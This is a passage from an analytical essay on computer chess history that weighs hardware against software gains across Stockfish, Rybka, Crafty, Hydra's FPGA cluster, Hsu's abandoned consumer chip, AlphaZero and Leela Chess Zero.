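A count of positions is an imperfect substitute for time. Stockfish relies on 64-bit operations, which are slow on older processors. It searched 125 times as many positions per second on a 2.4 GHz Athlon as on the 75 MHz Pentium, though the Athlon's clock was only 32 times as fast. Estimates based on clock speed therefore overstate how fast old computers run Stockfish. Measuring its speed on real old PCs, as hippke did in 2021, largely avoids this problem.

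The tests also gave Stockfish more memory than most 1994 computers had. Its default transposition table takes 128 megabytes, which was possible on a 486 but uncommon. The extra memory probably made little difference. If each entry takes 16 bytes, 83,000 positions fill only 1.3 megabytes. If each halving of the table lowers the rating by 7 points, shrinking it from 128 to 8 megabytes would lower the rating by 28.

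Testing a program against other versions of itself exaggerates differences in strength. The Stockfish team's tests put version 13 at 631 points above version 3, but the gap is 379 on the CCRL list, where both versions face many other programs. This error makes hippke's result more cautious, because subtracting exaggerated losses makes the slow copies look weaker than they were.

The starting rating of 3302 is more doubtful, since it comes from games between computers. If it is 200 points too high on the human scale, Stockfish needs to search about 340,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. That is 1,900 per second, which a 1995 Pentium could still manage.

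The most serious objection is that later computers helped make Stockfish so good. Its programmers test changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays huge numbers of games. Regan notes that testing on this scale now sets the weights in evaluation functions, which programmers used to choose largely by judgment. Nobody could have run so many games in 1994, so some of the apparent gain from software came from hardware. On the other hand, hippke thought Stockfish might run a few times faster on old processors if it were adapted to them.

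The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well a mid-1990s PC could have played with the right program, but it doesn't show that anyone could have written that program at the time.

### Why Deep Blue is a poor baseline

Comparing Stockfish with Deep Blue makes the software gain look enormous. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second. By Hsu's highest estimate, an ordinary computer would need 40,000 instructions per position, or 8 trillion instructions per second, to match that speed. Stockfish needed 68 million instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level, a ratio of about 118,000 to 1.

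Most of that ratio comes from the instructions needed to imitate a chess chip, which no PC program tried to do. The ratio also uses the highest available figures. With 10,000 instructions per position, the low end of Hsu's range, and Deep Blue's average of 126 million positions per second, it falls to about 18,500. With the 2,000 instructions that Hsu's team had assumed for the first version of the chip, it falls to 3,700.

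A PC program from the late 1990s is a better baseline. Fritz 5.32 had a rating of 2499 on a 200 MHz Pentium. If each doubling of speed adds 70 points, it would have needed a computer about 32 times as fast to reach 2850. Hippke's 2021 figures imply that Stockfish 8 could have reached 2850 at one thirty-sixth of that Pentium's speed, assuming that search speed rises in proportion to clock speed. Multiplying 32 by 36 gives a software gain of about 1,200-fold, which is 1 percent of the ratio based on Deep Blue.

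The gain is smaller at the level Fritz played. Stockfish needs to search about 20,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2499, and the Pentium could have searched about 3 million, so the gain there is 150-fold. Both figures for the gain could be wrong by several times, because they combine two rating lists and a rough estimate of the Pentium's speed. But they illustrate Christiano's point that the measured gain from software depends on the level of play.

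### Old programs on new computers

The second match was harder to arrange. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke explains that Fritz could not connect to modern testing software until version 7, released in 2001. Rebel 6.0 could, because Ed Schröder had converted it. Running on a modern computer, it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish.

Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was 1,129 points below Stockfish 13's on a modern computer. By the Elo formula, a gap that large should still produce about three draws in 1,000 games. Rebel ran on a much faster computer in the match, which should have narrowed the gap, yet it didn't draw once. But the programs used no opening books, so many of the games may have been similar. The match could show only that Rebel would need far more computing power than hippke had given it.

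In one test, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those eight years, and an eightfold speedup added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. The test used only fast games of about 30 seconds.

From these results, hippke concluded that software explained 50 to 70 percent of the progress. The calculation divides the 189 points from hardware by the gap between the two versions, but that gap comes only from software. Total progress is the sum of the two:

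- With the CCRL gap of 379 points, software's share is 379 ÷ (379 + 189) = 67 percent.
- With the Stockfish team's gap of 631 points, it is 631 ÷ (631 + 189) = 77 percent.
- In doublings of speed, a 32-fold software gain is worth five and an eightfold hardware gain is worth three, so software's share is 63 percent.

### A phone against a desktop

In 2014 Albert Silver, an editor at ChessBase, heard two strong players claim that chess programs had improved in the previous decade only because computers were faster. Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) describes a match to test this claim. Komodo 8, then a leading program, played on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program running on a four-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 plies on the phone as on the desktop.

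Silver entered the moves by hand, so the match was limited to six games. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, and the programs played three openings twice, switching colors. Komodo won four games and drew two. A 5–1 score implies a lead of 280 rating points, but with so few games the true lead could have been as small as 100.

A 50-fold difference in speed is 5.6 doublings, or about 340 points at 60 points per doubling. Adding the 280-point lead suggests that the programs differed by about 620 points on equal hardware. One reader objected that a 2006 program might not make good use of a 2014 processor, in which case Shredder's real speed advantage was less than 50-fold. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that software hadn't improved.

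The SSDF had similar results by 2008. Rybka 3 on a single 1.2 GHz processor scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 on four 2.4 GHz cores, and 20–20 against Zappa on the same four-core computer.

### The 70–30 split

In a discussion under Christiano's post, hippke roughly estimated that software accounts for 70 percent of progress and hardware for 30, and offered the estimate as something to be tested. Stockfish had gained 700 points in about eight years at constant speed. Over the same period, hippke wrote, computing power had risen 400-fold and added 375 points, at about 70 points per doubling.

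The arithmetic in hippke's estimate is wrong. A 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which add 605 points at 70 points each and reduce software's share to 54 percent. A gain of 375 points would take only a 41-fold increase, so "400" may be a slip for 40. Even then, software's share is 65 percent, which hippke rounded up.

Neither figure fits the eightfold increase that hippke later measured for 2013 to 2021. The 700 points may also be too high if they came from Stockfish's tests against itself. Reducing them in the same proportion as the gap between versions 3 and 13 leaves about 420. These changes move the answer a long way:

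| Increase in computing | Points from hardware | Software's share if it added 700 points | Software's share if it added 420 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-fold | 605 | 54% | 41% |
| 40-fold | 373 | 65% | 53% |
| 8-fold | 210 | 77% | 67% |

The rating gain from doubling a computer's speed is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey of ways to measure research progress, uses Stockfish's own data to convert a rating gain of *E* points into a speedup of exp(*E*/143), which implies about 99 points per doubling. Hardware's share would be larger at that rate, although hippke's experiment found a much smaller gain at high speeds.

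### The dispute over Crafty

In 2010, Hyatt had found nearly the opposite split between faster processors and better programs. In *Final results*, a post on a chess programming forum, he compared the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same computer, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version was 360 points stronger.

To measure the effect of hardware, Hyatt gave the 1995 version half its normal time and then a quarter. Its rating fell 76 points with the first cut and another 88 with the second. The same version searched 20,000 positions per second on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995 and 30 million on a six-core processor in 2010. Hyatt reduced the second figure to 22.5 million because processors working in parallel waste some of their work, which left an increase of about 1,100-fold, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, hardware had added 800 points, and software accounted for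 the remaining 31 percent of the total gain.

A blog post by VandeWettering (2014), *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, repeats the result but places the thousandfold increase in speed between 1995 and 2006. Hyatt's faster computer was from 2010, so the figure would greatly exaggerate how much hardware had improved by 2006.

Crafty was among the leading PC programs in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 Hyatt thought it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka. Counting that gap as software progress raises software's share to between 41 and 45 percent. In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, Dailey also added 300 points for software but valued each doubling of processor speed at 60. On those figures, software had added 677 points and hardware about 630, so software's share was 52 percent.

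The two programmers also disagreed about which computers to compare. Dailey found that Rebel ran only about 100 times as fast on a single modern processor, and noted that better computers than the 90 MHz Pentium existed in 1995. Hyatt replied that nearly everyone had used Intel PCs in 1995 and still did, and that few people could run their programs on anything more exotic. Comparing Intel PCs makes sense for a history of PC chess, but the speedup still depends on how well each program uses a new processor.

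### Estimates for the whole history

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, with roughly half of the gain due to hardware. She called the estimates of hardware's effect "very noisy". One of her sources was the SSDF's 2008 switch to test computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The switch raised ratings by an average of 120 points.

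Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attributed much more of the improvement to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a statistical study of chess programs' ratings and computing power from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including better software.

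This is weak evidence that software contributed only 12 percent. Programs and computers improved together for six decades, so comparing ratings with computing power counts software gains as hardware gains. After 1997, the top programs improved while the machines running them got slower. Deep Fritz won its 2006 match by a wider margin than Deep Blue had in 1997, at roughly one-thirteenth of Deep Blue's speed.

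### From 1997 to 2006

The SSDF tested many programs on more than one computer, so its ratings can separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better software for these years. Dann Corbit posted the SSDF's December 2014 list in the forum discussion *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*. That list's ratings for older programs differ by a few points from those published at the time.

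The gain from the 1997 leader, HIARCS 6.0 on a 200 MHz Pentium, to the 2006 leader, Rybka 1.2 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, divides as follows:

| Part of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Total, from 2421 to 2906 | 485 |
| Moving from the Pentium to a 450 MHz K6-2, average of five programs | 69 |
| Moving from the K6-2 to the Athlon, average of 13 programs | 90 |
| Remainder, from better software | 326 |

Better programs account for 67 percent of the gain. The SSDF's reductions to all the ratings on its list don't affect this calculation, which uses only differences between ratings. The Athlon added between 48 and 135 points, depending on the program. The SSDF allowed 72 points for it, according to ChessBase's *shredder tops the ratings lists* (2002). Using that figure would raise software's share to 71 percent.

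But the Athlon was out of date by 2006, so the calculation leaves out some hardware progress. The SSDF's next test computer had a four-core processor that Intel introduced in early 2007. Including the 120 points gained from that change raises hardware's contribution to 279 points and lowers software's share to 54 percent. A good home PC at the end of 2006 would fall between the two test computers in speed.

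Software's share also depends on which program the comparison starts from. Fritz 5.32, which appeared soon after HIARCS 6.0, was 78 rating points stronger on the same Pentium. Starting from Fritz instead lowers software's share to between 47 and 61 percent.

Search speeds provide a separate check on how much came from better programs. In early 1997, Deep Blue was 360 to 900 times as fast as the fastest commercial program on a PC, a gap of 8.5 to 9.8 doublings. By late 2006, the gap was 28-fold, or 4.8 doublings. If a home PC played as well as Deep Blue by then, better software must have made up for the remaining gap, which was 49 to 57 percent of the original, measured in doublings. Software probably contributed more than that, because Hsu's laboratory games suggest that a Deep Blue chip was stronger than PC programs even at equal speed.

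Most of Rybka's advantage over the programs of 1999 didn't depend on a modern computer. The best evidence is a test of its first strong version, from December 2005, on the 450 MHz K6-2, which the SSDF had been using in 1999. Rybka was rated 2774, with a margin of error of almost 70 points. That was 175 points above Chess Tiger 12.0, the leading program of 1999, on the same processor. Rybka's rating was also within the margin of error for Deep Blue's, so a home PC from 1999 might have matched Deep Blue if Rybka had existed then.

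Programs running on the old Athlon kept getting stronger after 2006. SSDF (2020) rates HIARCS 14 at 3100 on that processor, almost 200 points above Rybka 1.2.

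## Did special hardware ever regain the lead?

Chess hardware probably led again from about 2004 to 2007. In those years Hydra, a cluster of PCs with chess circuits on plug-in cards, beat grandmasters and the leading PC programs. In 2017 AlphaZero beat the best PC program while running on special Google processors designed for machine learning, not chess. Programs for ordinary processors caught up with Hydra and AlphaZero within about three years each.

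### Hsu's consumer chip

In 1999 Hsu announced a start-up that would make a chess chip for consumers. Deep Blue's chips were made with a 0.6-micron process, which was already out of date. Newer processes made smaller, faster circuits. Hsu calculated that a new design in a 0.35-micron process could search about 30 million positions per second, 12 to 15 times as many as one Deep Blue chip. A desktop computer with this chip might beat the world champion "as early as the year 2000". At 0.18 microns, one chip with four chess processors could be faster than the whole of Deep Blue.

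Five of the chips, each searching 30 million positions per second, would together have exceeded Deep Blue's average of 126 million if they lost little speed by working in parallel. Hsu had suggested plugging a small group of them into a PC if one was not enough. But his team's earlier forecasts had been too high. The first Deep Blue chip reached only about half the speed they had predicted in 1995.

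Hsu left IBM in October 1999 and gave a talk at Microsoft about a week later. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999), a listener's report, describes his plan for a card with a single chess processor that would fit into a normal PC. IBM had given him permission to build on the Deep Blue chip, but he was still looking for private backers and had not started work. He now expected to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 and put his chance of winning at better than even. He also wanted the option of using null-move pruning, a shortcut that Deep Blue had avoided.

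The match fell through within three months. *THE WEEK IN CHESS 271* (Crowther, 2000) printed both sides' accounts. Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, said Kasparov would play a computer under the right conditions but would not risk his title against an untested machine. Williams wanted substantial prize money and wanted Hsu to build the machine first and prove it against other programs. Hsu preferred a match without the title, but the sponsors he knew seemed interested only in a title match.

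By Hsu's account, the chip was stopped by something other than lack of money. He had spent over a year and some of his own money on the license, and IBM would not consider granting it until he could build a machine without further funding. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a newspaper column, reports the reasons he gave in an open letter. He said the existing chip was not commercially viable, so he would have to design a new one, and he found it hard to muster the energy without a match. He thought a new chess chip might appear only as a by-product of a chip for shogi (Japanese chess).

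The chip would have been hard to sell anyway, because by 2000 a PC program could beat nearly everyone who might buy a chess card. If Hsu had finished the chip by 2002, it might still have been the best player in the world. At 30 million positions per second, it would have been about ten times as fast as the server on which Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik that October.

### How Hydra worked

Christian Donninger, an Austrian programmer, avoided the cost of manufacturing a chip by using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA is a mass-produced chip full of small logic blocks. A designer loads a file that sets what each block does and how the blocks connect, and can change the circuit by loading another.

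Donninger's first machine, Brutus, used an FPGA card in a standard PC. ChessBase funded it, hoping to sell a commercial version. Besides speed, the FPGA let Donninger add chess knowledge without slowing the search, as each addition does in a PC program. The new circuit works at the same time as the others, so it only takes up space on the chip.

Brutus finished third at the 2002 world computer championship and fourth in 2003. The second result left the team looking for a new sponsor, which it found in the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. The project manager, Ali Nasir Mohammed, explained why PAL stepped in in ChessBase's *All about the Hydra chess project* (2004). PAL already owned clusters of computers and had let the developers of the leading PC programs test their work on them. At the 2003 championship in Graz, Mohammed saw Brutus beat Fritz. PAL then took over the project, which became Hydra.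 It hoped to sell similar clusters, with or without FPGAs, for matching fingerprints and DNA.

Hydra divided its search much as Deep Blue had. The PCs searched the first plies in software, and the FPGA cards searched the last few and evaluated the final positions. Using the cards for evaluation alone would have been too slow. In the forum discussion *FPGA chess*, an engineer posting as matthewlai pointed out that even if a card evaluated a position instantly, sending it the position and getting the answer back would take far longer than an ordinary processor needs to evaluate the position itself.

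Suppose each exchange between the PC and a Hydra card takes ten millionths of a second. The card searched about five million positions per second, so it could have searched 50 positions in that time. If the PC sent one position at a time, the card would be idle for about 98 percent of the time. If each job covered 5,000 positions, it would be idle for only about 1 percent of the time.

Press reports overstated Hydra's speed. Mail & Guardian's *Beaten by a microchip* (2005) described a 64-way cluster that analyzed 200 million moves per second. University of Siegen's *HYDRA*, a page by the machine's co-designer Ulf Lorenz, reports that Hydra worked about 17 times as fast with 32 processors as with one, for a net speed of 85 million positions per second and a gross speed of about 120 million.

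Hydra was therefore no faster than Deep Blue had been eight years earlier. But it used null-move pruning and searched about 18 plies deep, whereas Deep Blue's ordinary search had reached 12. Searching 18 plies in three minutes at that speed requires an effective branching factor of just under 4, compared with 6 for a full-width search.

### How strong was Hydra?

In June 2005 Hydra played a six-game match in London against Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, at the normal tournament pace. It won five games and drew one. In the draw, Adams saved "an essentially lost position", according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005).

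By the Elo formula, a score of 5.5 out of six implies a lead of 417 points. Adams was rated a little above 2700, so Hydra's performance rating was above 3100. The calculation used earlier for Deep Blue puts the low end of the 95 percent range at about 210 points above Adams, or just over 2900. Lorenz's page gives an estimate of more than 3000 for Hydra's level. A spectator posting as Werewolf (2022), in *Hydra vs. Todays Top*, recalled that Donninger had privately put Hydra at 3100 just after the match.

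Hydra's other results in this period were nearly as good:

| Event | Hydra's score | Comparison with PC programs |
|---|---|---|
| Paderborn, February 2004 | 6.5 out of 7 | First, ahead of Fritz and Shredder |
| Leiden, April 2004 | 6.5 out of 9 | Second, 1.5 points behind Shredder |
| Match with Shredder, Abu Dhabi, August 2004 | 5.5 out of 8 | Three wins and five draws |
| Bilbao, October 2004, against grandmasters | 3.5 out of 4 | Level with Fritz on a laptop |
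| Paderborn, February 2005 | 8 out of 9 | First, with a win over Shredder |

IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports the Bilbao result. The result doesn't show that a laptop was as strong as Hydra, because four games are too few and both machines won nearly all their games. By then, matches against people had become a poor way to compare the best computers.

The Shredder match is more useful. ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* gives a final score that implies a lead of 137 rating points for Hydra, with a 95 percent range of about 15 to 310. Hydra ran on 16 processors with FPGA cards, while Shredder ran on a server with four processors, so the result is good evidence that Hydra was the stronger machine, but not that its program was better.

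### Rybka catches up

Rybka probably passed Hydra around 2007. Larry Kaufman, who later worked on Rybka, gave that date from memory in the discussion of Hydra and modern programs. Joost Buijs said in the *FPGA chess* thread that Rybka had beaten Hydra easily, but he gave no games or scores.

The SSDF list supports Kaufman's date. In 2007 it rated Rybka 135 points above Shredder 8.0, the version that lost to Hydra, on the same processor. Hydra's lead over Shredder in 2004 had been almost exactly the same. On a four-processor server like Shredder's, Rybka should therefore have been about as strong as the 2004 Hydra. The Hydra that beat Adams had twice as many processors as the 2004 machine, so Rybka might have needed up to another year to match it. The wide margin of error in the Shredder match makes any exact date doubtful.

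Hydra last played in June 2006, when it tied for fifth place in an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs. The sponsors decided to end the project, and the grandmaster Christopher Lutz, a member of the team, announced its end in June 2009. Buijs assumed that the sponsors gave up because of Rybka, but PAL may have had another reason. It wanted to advertise its clusters, and a second crushing win over a grandmaster would have added little to the first.

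### The problem of frozen designs

The main engineering argument against chess hardware is that a chip's design stays fixed for years while processors and programs keep improving. The Deep Blue chip took more than three years to design. A PC programmer could test a new idea in a day, and next year's processor would run the same program faster without any extra work.

The top rating on the SSDF list rose by about 485 points from 1997 to 2006, or 54 a year. As a rough estimate, if each doubling of speed adds 70 points, a chip ten times as fast as a PC has an advantage of about 230 points. PC programs would make that up in a little over four years. If the chip takes three years to design and is ten times as fast only as the PCs on sale when work begins, most of the advantage has gone before it plays a game. A machine with hundreds of chips can stay ahead for longer, but it costs far more.

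Mistakes are also expensive. The *FPGA chess* thread gives typical costs for the two kinds of chip:

| | Cost before the first unit | Cost of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA | $100 | $10 |
| Chip made for one purpose | $1 million | $1 |

At these prices, the purpose-made chip becomes cheaper only after about 111,000 units. Its designer has to sell that many chess cards or find a sponsor like IBM. A small design error can mean paying to have the chip manufactured again, and matthewlai noted that such errors have bankrupted small companies. An FPGA's owner can correct the circuit by loading a new file.

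Hydra's match with Shredder shows why this was useful. In the fifth game, Hydra outplayed Shredder until move 42, when a special rule for positions with bishops on opposite colors led Hydra to make a terrible move. Two days later, while the match was still in progress, ChessBase reported that Donninger had fixed the rule. Deep Blue's team could also change the value of a feature between games. They could have connected an external FPGA to detect new features, but they didn't use one in the 1997 match.

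Reprogrammable chips avoid the problem of a frozen design, but they lose much of the speed that justified special hardware. An FPGA is slower than a purpose-made chip of the same generation because its adjustable connections take up room and delay signals. Each of Hydra's cards searched five million positions per second in 2005, only about twice as many as a Deep Blue chip in 1997. Over roughly the same period, PC programs became at least 12 times as fast. By then, one card was hardly faster than one good PC, although it calculated more about each position.

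In the same thread, Robert Hyatt concluded that fast processors with many cores had made FPGAs "not worth the effort and hassle". matthewlai was more hopeful about chips that combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor, since they would remove the delay in sending positions between the two. Another participant replied that the boards then available cost about $1,000 and had weak processors and only one gigabyte of memory.

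Rybka's developers later tried a cluster of ordinary computers instead. Werewolf tested a version with 188 processor cores and remembered it as stronger than Houdini 3, a rival program, running on 12. But he expected that Stockfish 15, released in 2022, would need only a single core to beat the cluster. A large machine made of ordinary parts also loses its lead if its program stops improving.

### AlphaZero

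In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 over 100 games, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess and learned everything else by playing against itself. Around 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) generated these games, and another 64 trained the program on them. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

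A TPU is a chip built for the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that neural networks require. It has no move generator or circuits for pawns or kings, and DeepMind used the same processors to train AlphaZero to play shogi and Go. AlphaZero was therefore not a custom chess machine like Belle or Deep Blue. DeepMind could change how AlphaZero judged positions by training another network on the same hardware.

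AlphaZero's search also worked differently. For each position, its neural network gives an estimate of the result and a probability for every legal move. The search then repeats three steps:

1. It follows a line from the current position, preferring moves that have scored well so far or that have a high probability but have had few trials.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
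3. The search adds this value to the running average of every move along the line.

When its search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. It beat Stockfish using only four TPUs during a game, and searched about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it spent nearly 900 times as long on each position. Deep Blue had taken the opposite approach and tried to make up for simpler evaluation by searching more positions than any other machine.

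Stockfish's developers objected to the conditions. Stockfish 8 was a year old, and it had only one gigabyte for its transposition table while running on 64 processor threads. Both sides had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on difficult positions, as it was designed to. It also played without an opening book.

DeepMind answered most of these complaints with a second match, published in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with an opening book. AlphaZero's implied lead fell from 100 rating points in the first match to 52 in the second, so the objections were reasonable, but better conditions did not remove its advantage.

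### How ordinary computers matched it

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so later programs could not play against it, just as they could not play against Deep Blue. Developers could only reproduce AlphaZero's method or test their programs against Stockfish.

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started Leela Chess Zero in early 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's results in public. Volunteers had no TPUs, so they ran the training games on home computers, mostly on graphics cards, which are also good at the arithmetic of neural networks. In February 2019 Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition, to Stockfish by 50.5–49.5. That May it won the next final 53.5–46.5. A few points in 100 games, most of them draws, could easily be luck, but the Stockfish it faced was much newer than the one AlphaZero had beaten in its main matches, so Leela had probably reached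 AlphaZero's level within 14 to 17 months.

Leela still needed a graphics card to play its best. The step back to ordinary processors came from shogi, the game for which Hsu had hoped to design a chip. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu invented a network small enough to evaluate positions inside a fast alpha-beta search. Most of its computation is in the first layer, which adds up learned numbers for the pieces and squares on the board. Most moves change only a few of the inputs, so the program can update these sums instead of recalculating them. Deep Blue's fast evaluation updated its piece values in the same way. A king move requires more recalculation.

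Stockfish adopted this kind of network in August 2020 and released it the next month in version 12. Against Stockfish 11, version 12 won about ten times as many game pairs as it lost. The release came two years and nine months after AlphaZero's announcement, which is the longest reasonable estimate of the lag. Stockfish had kept improving before then, and its narrow win over Leela in February 2019 suggests that an ordinary processor may have matched AlphaZero much sooner.

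Special hardware still contributed to the result, because Stockfish's developers later trained its networks on positions from Leela's games, which volunteers had produced on graphics cards. A PC can run a finished network without repeating the training.

Stockfish 19, which runs on ordinary processors, leads Pohl's rating list in 2026. Leela remains the best-known program that relies on graphics cards. The chess circuits built since Hydra are mostly student and hobby projects.
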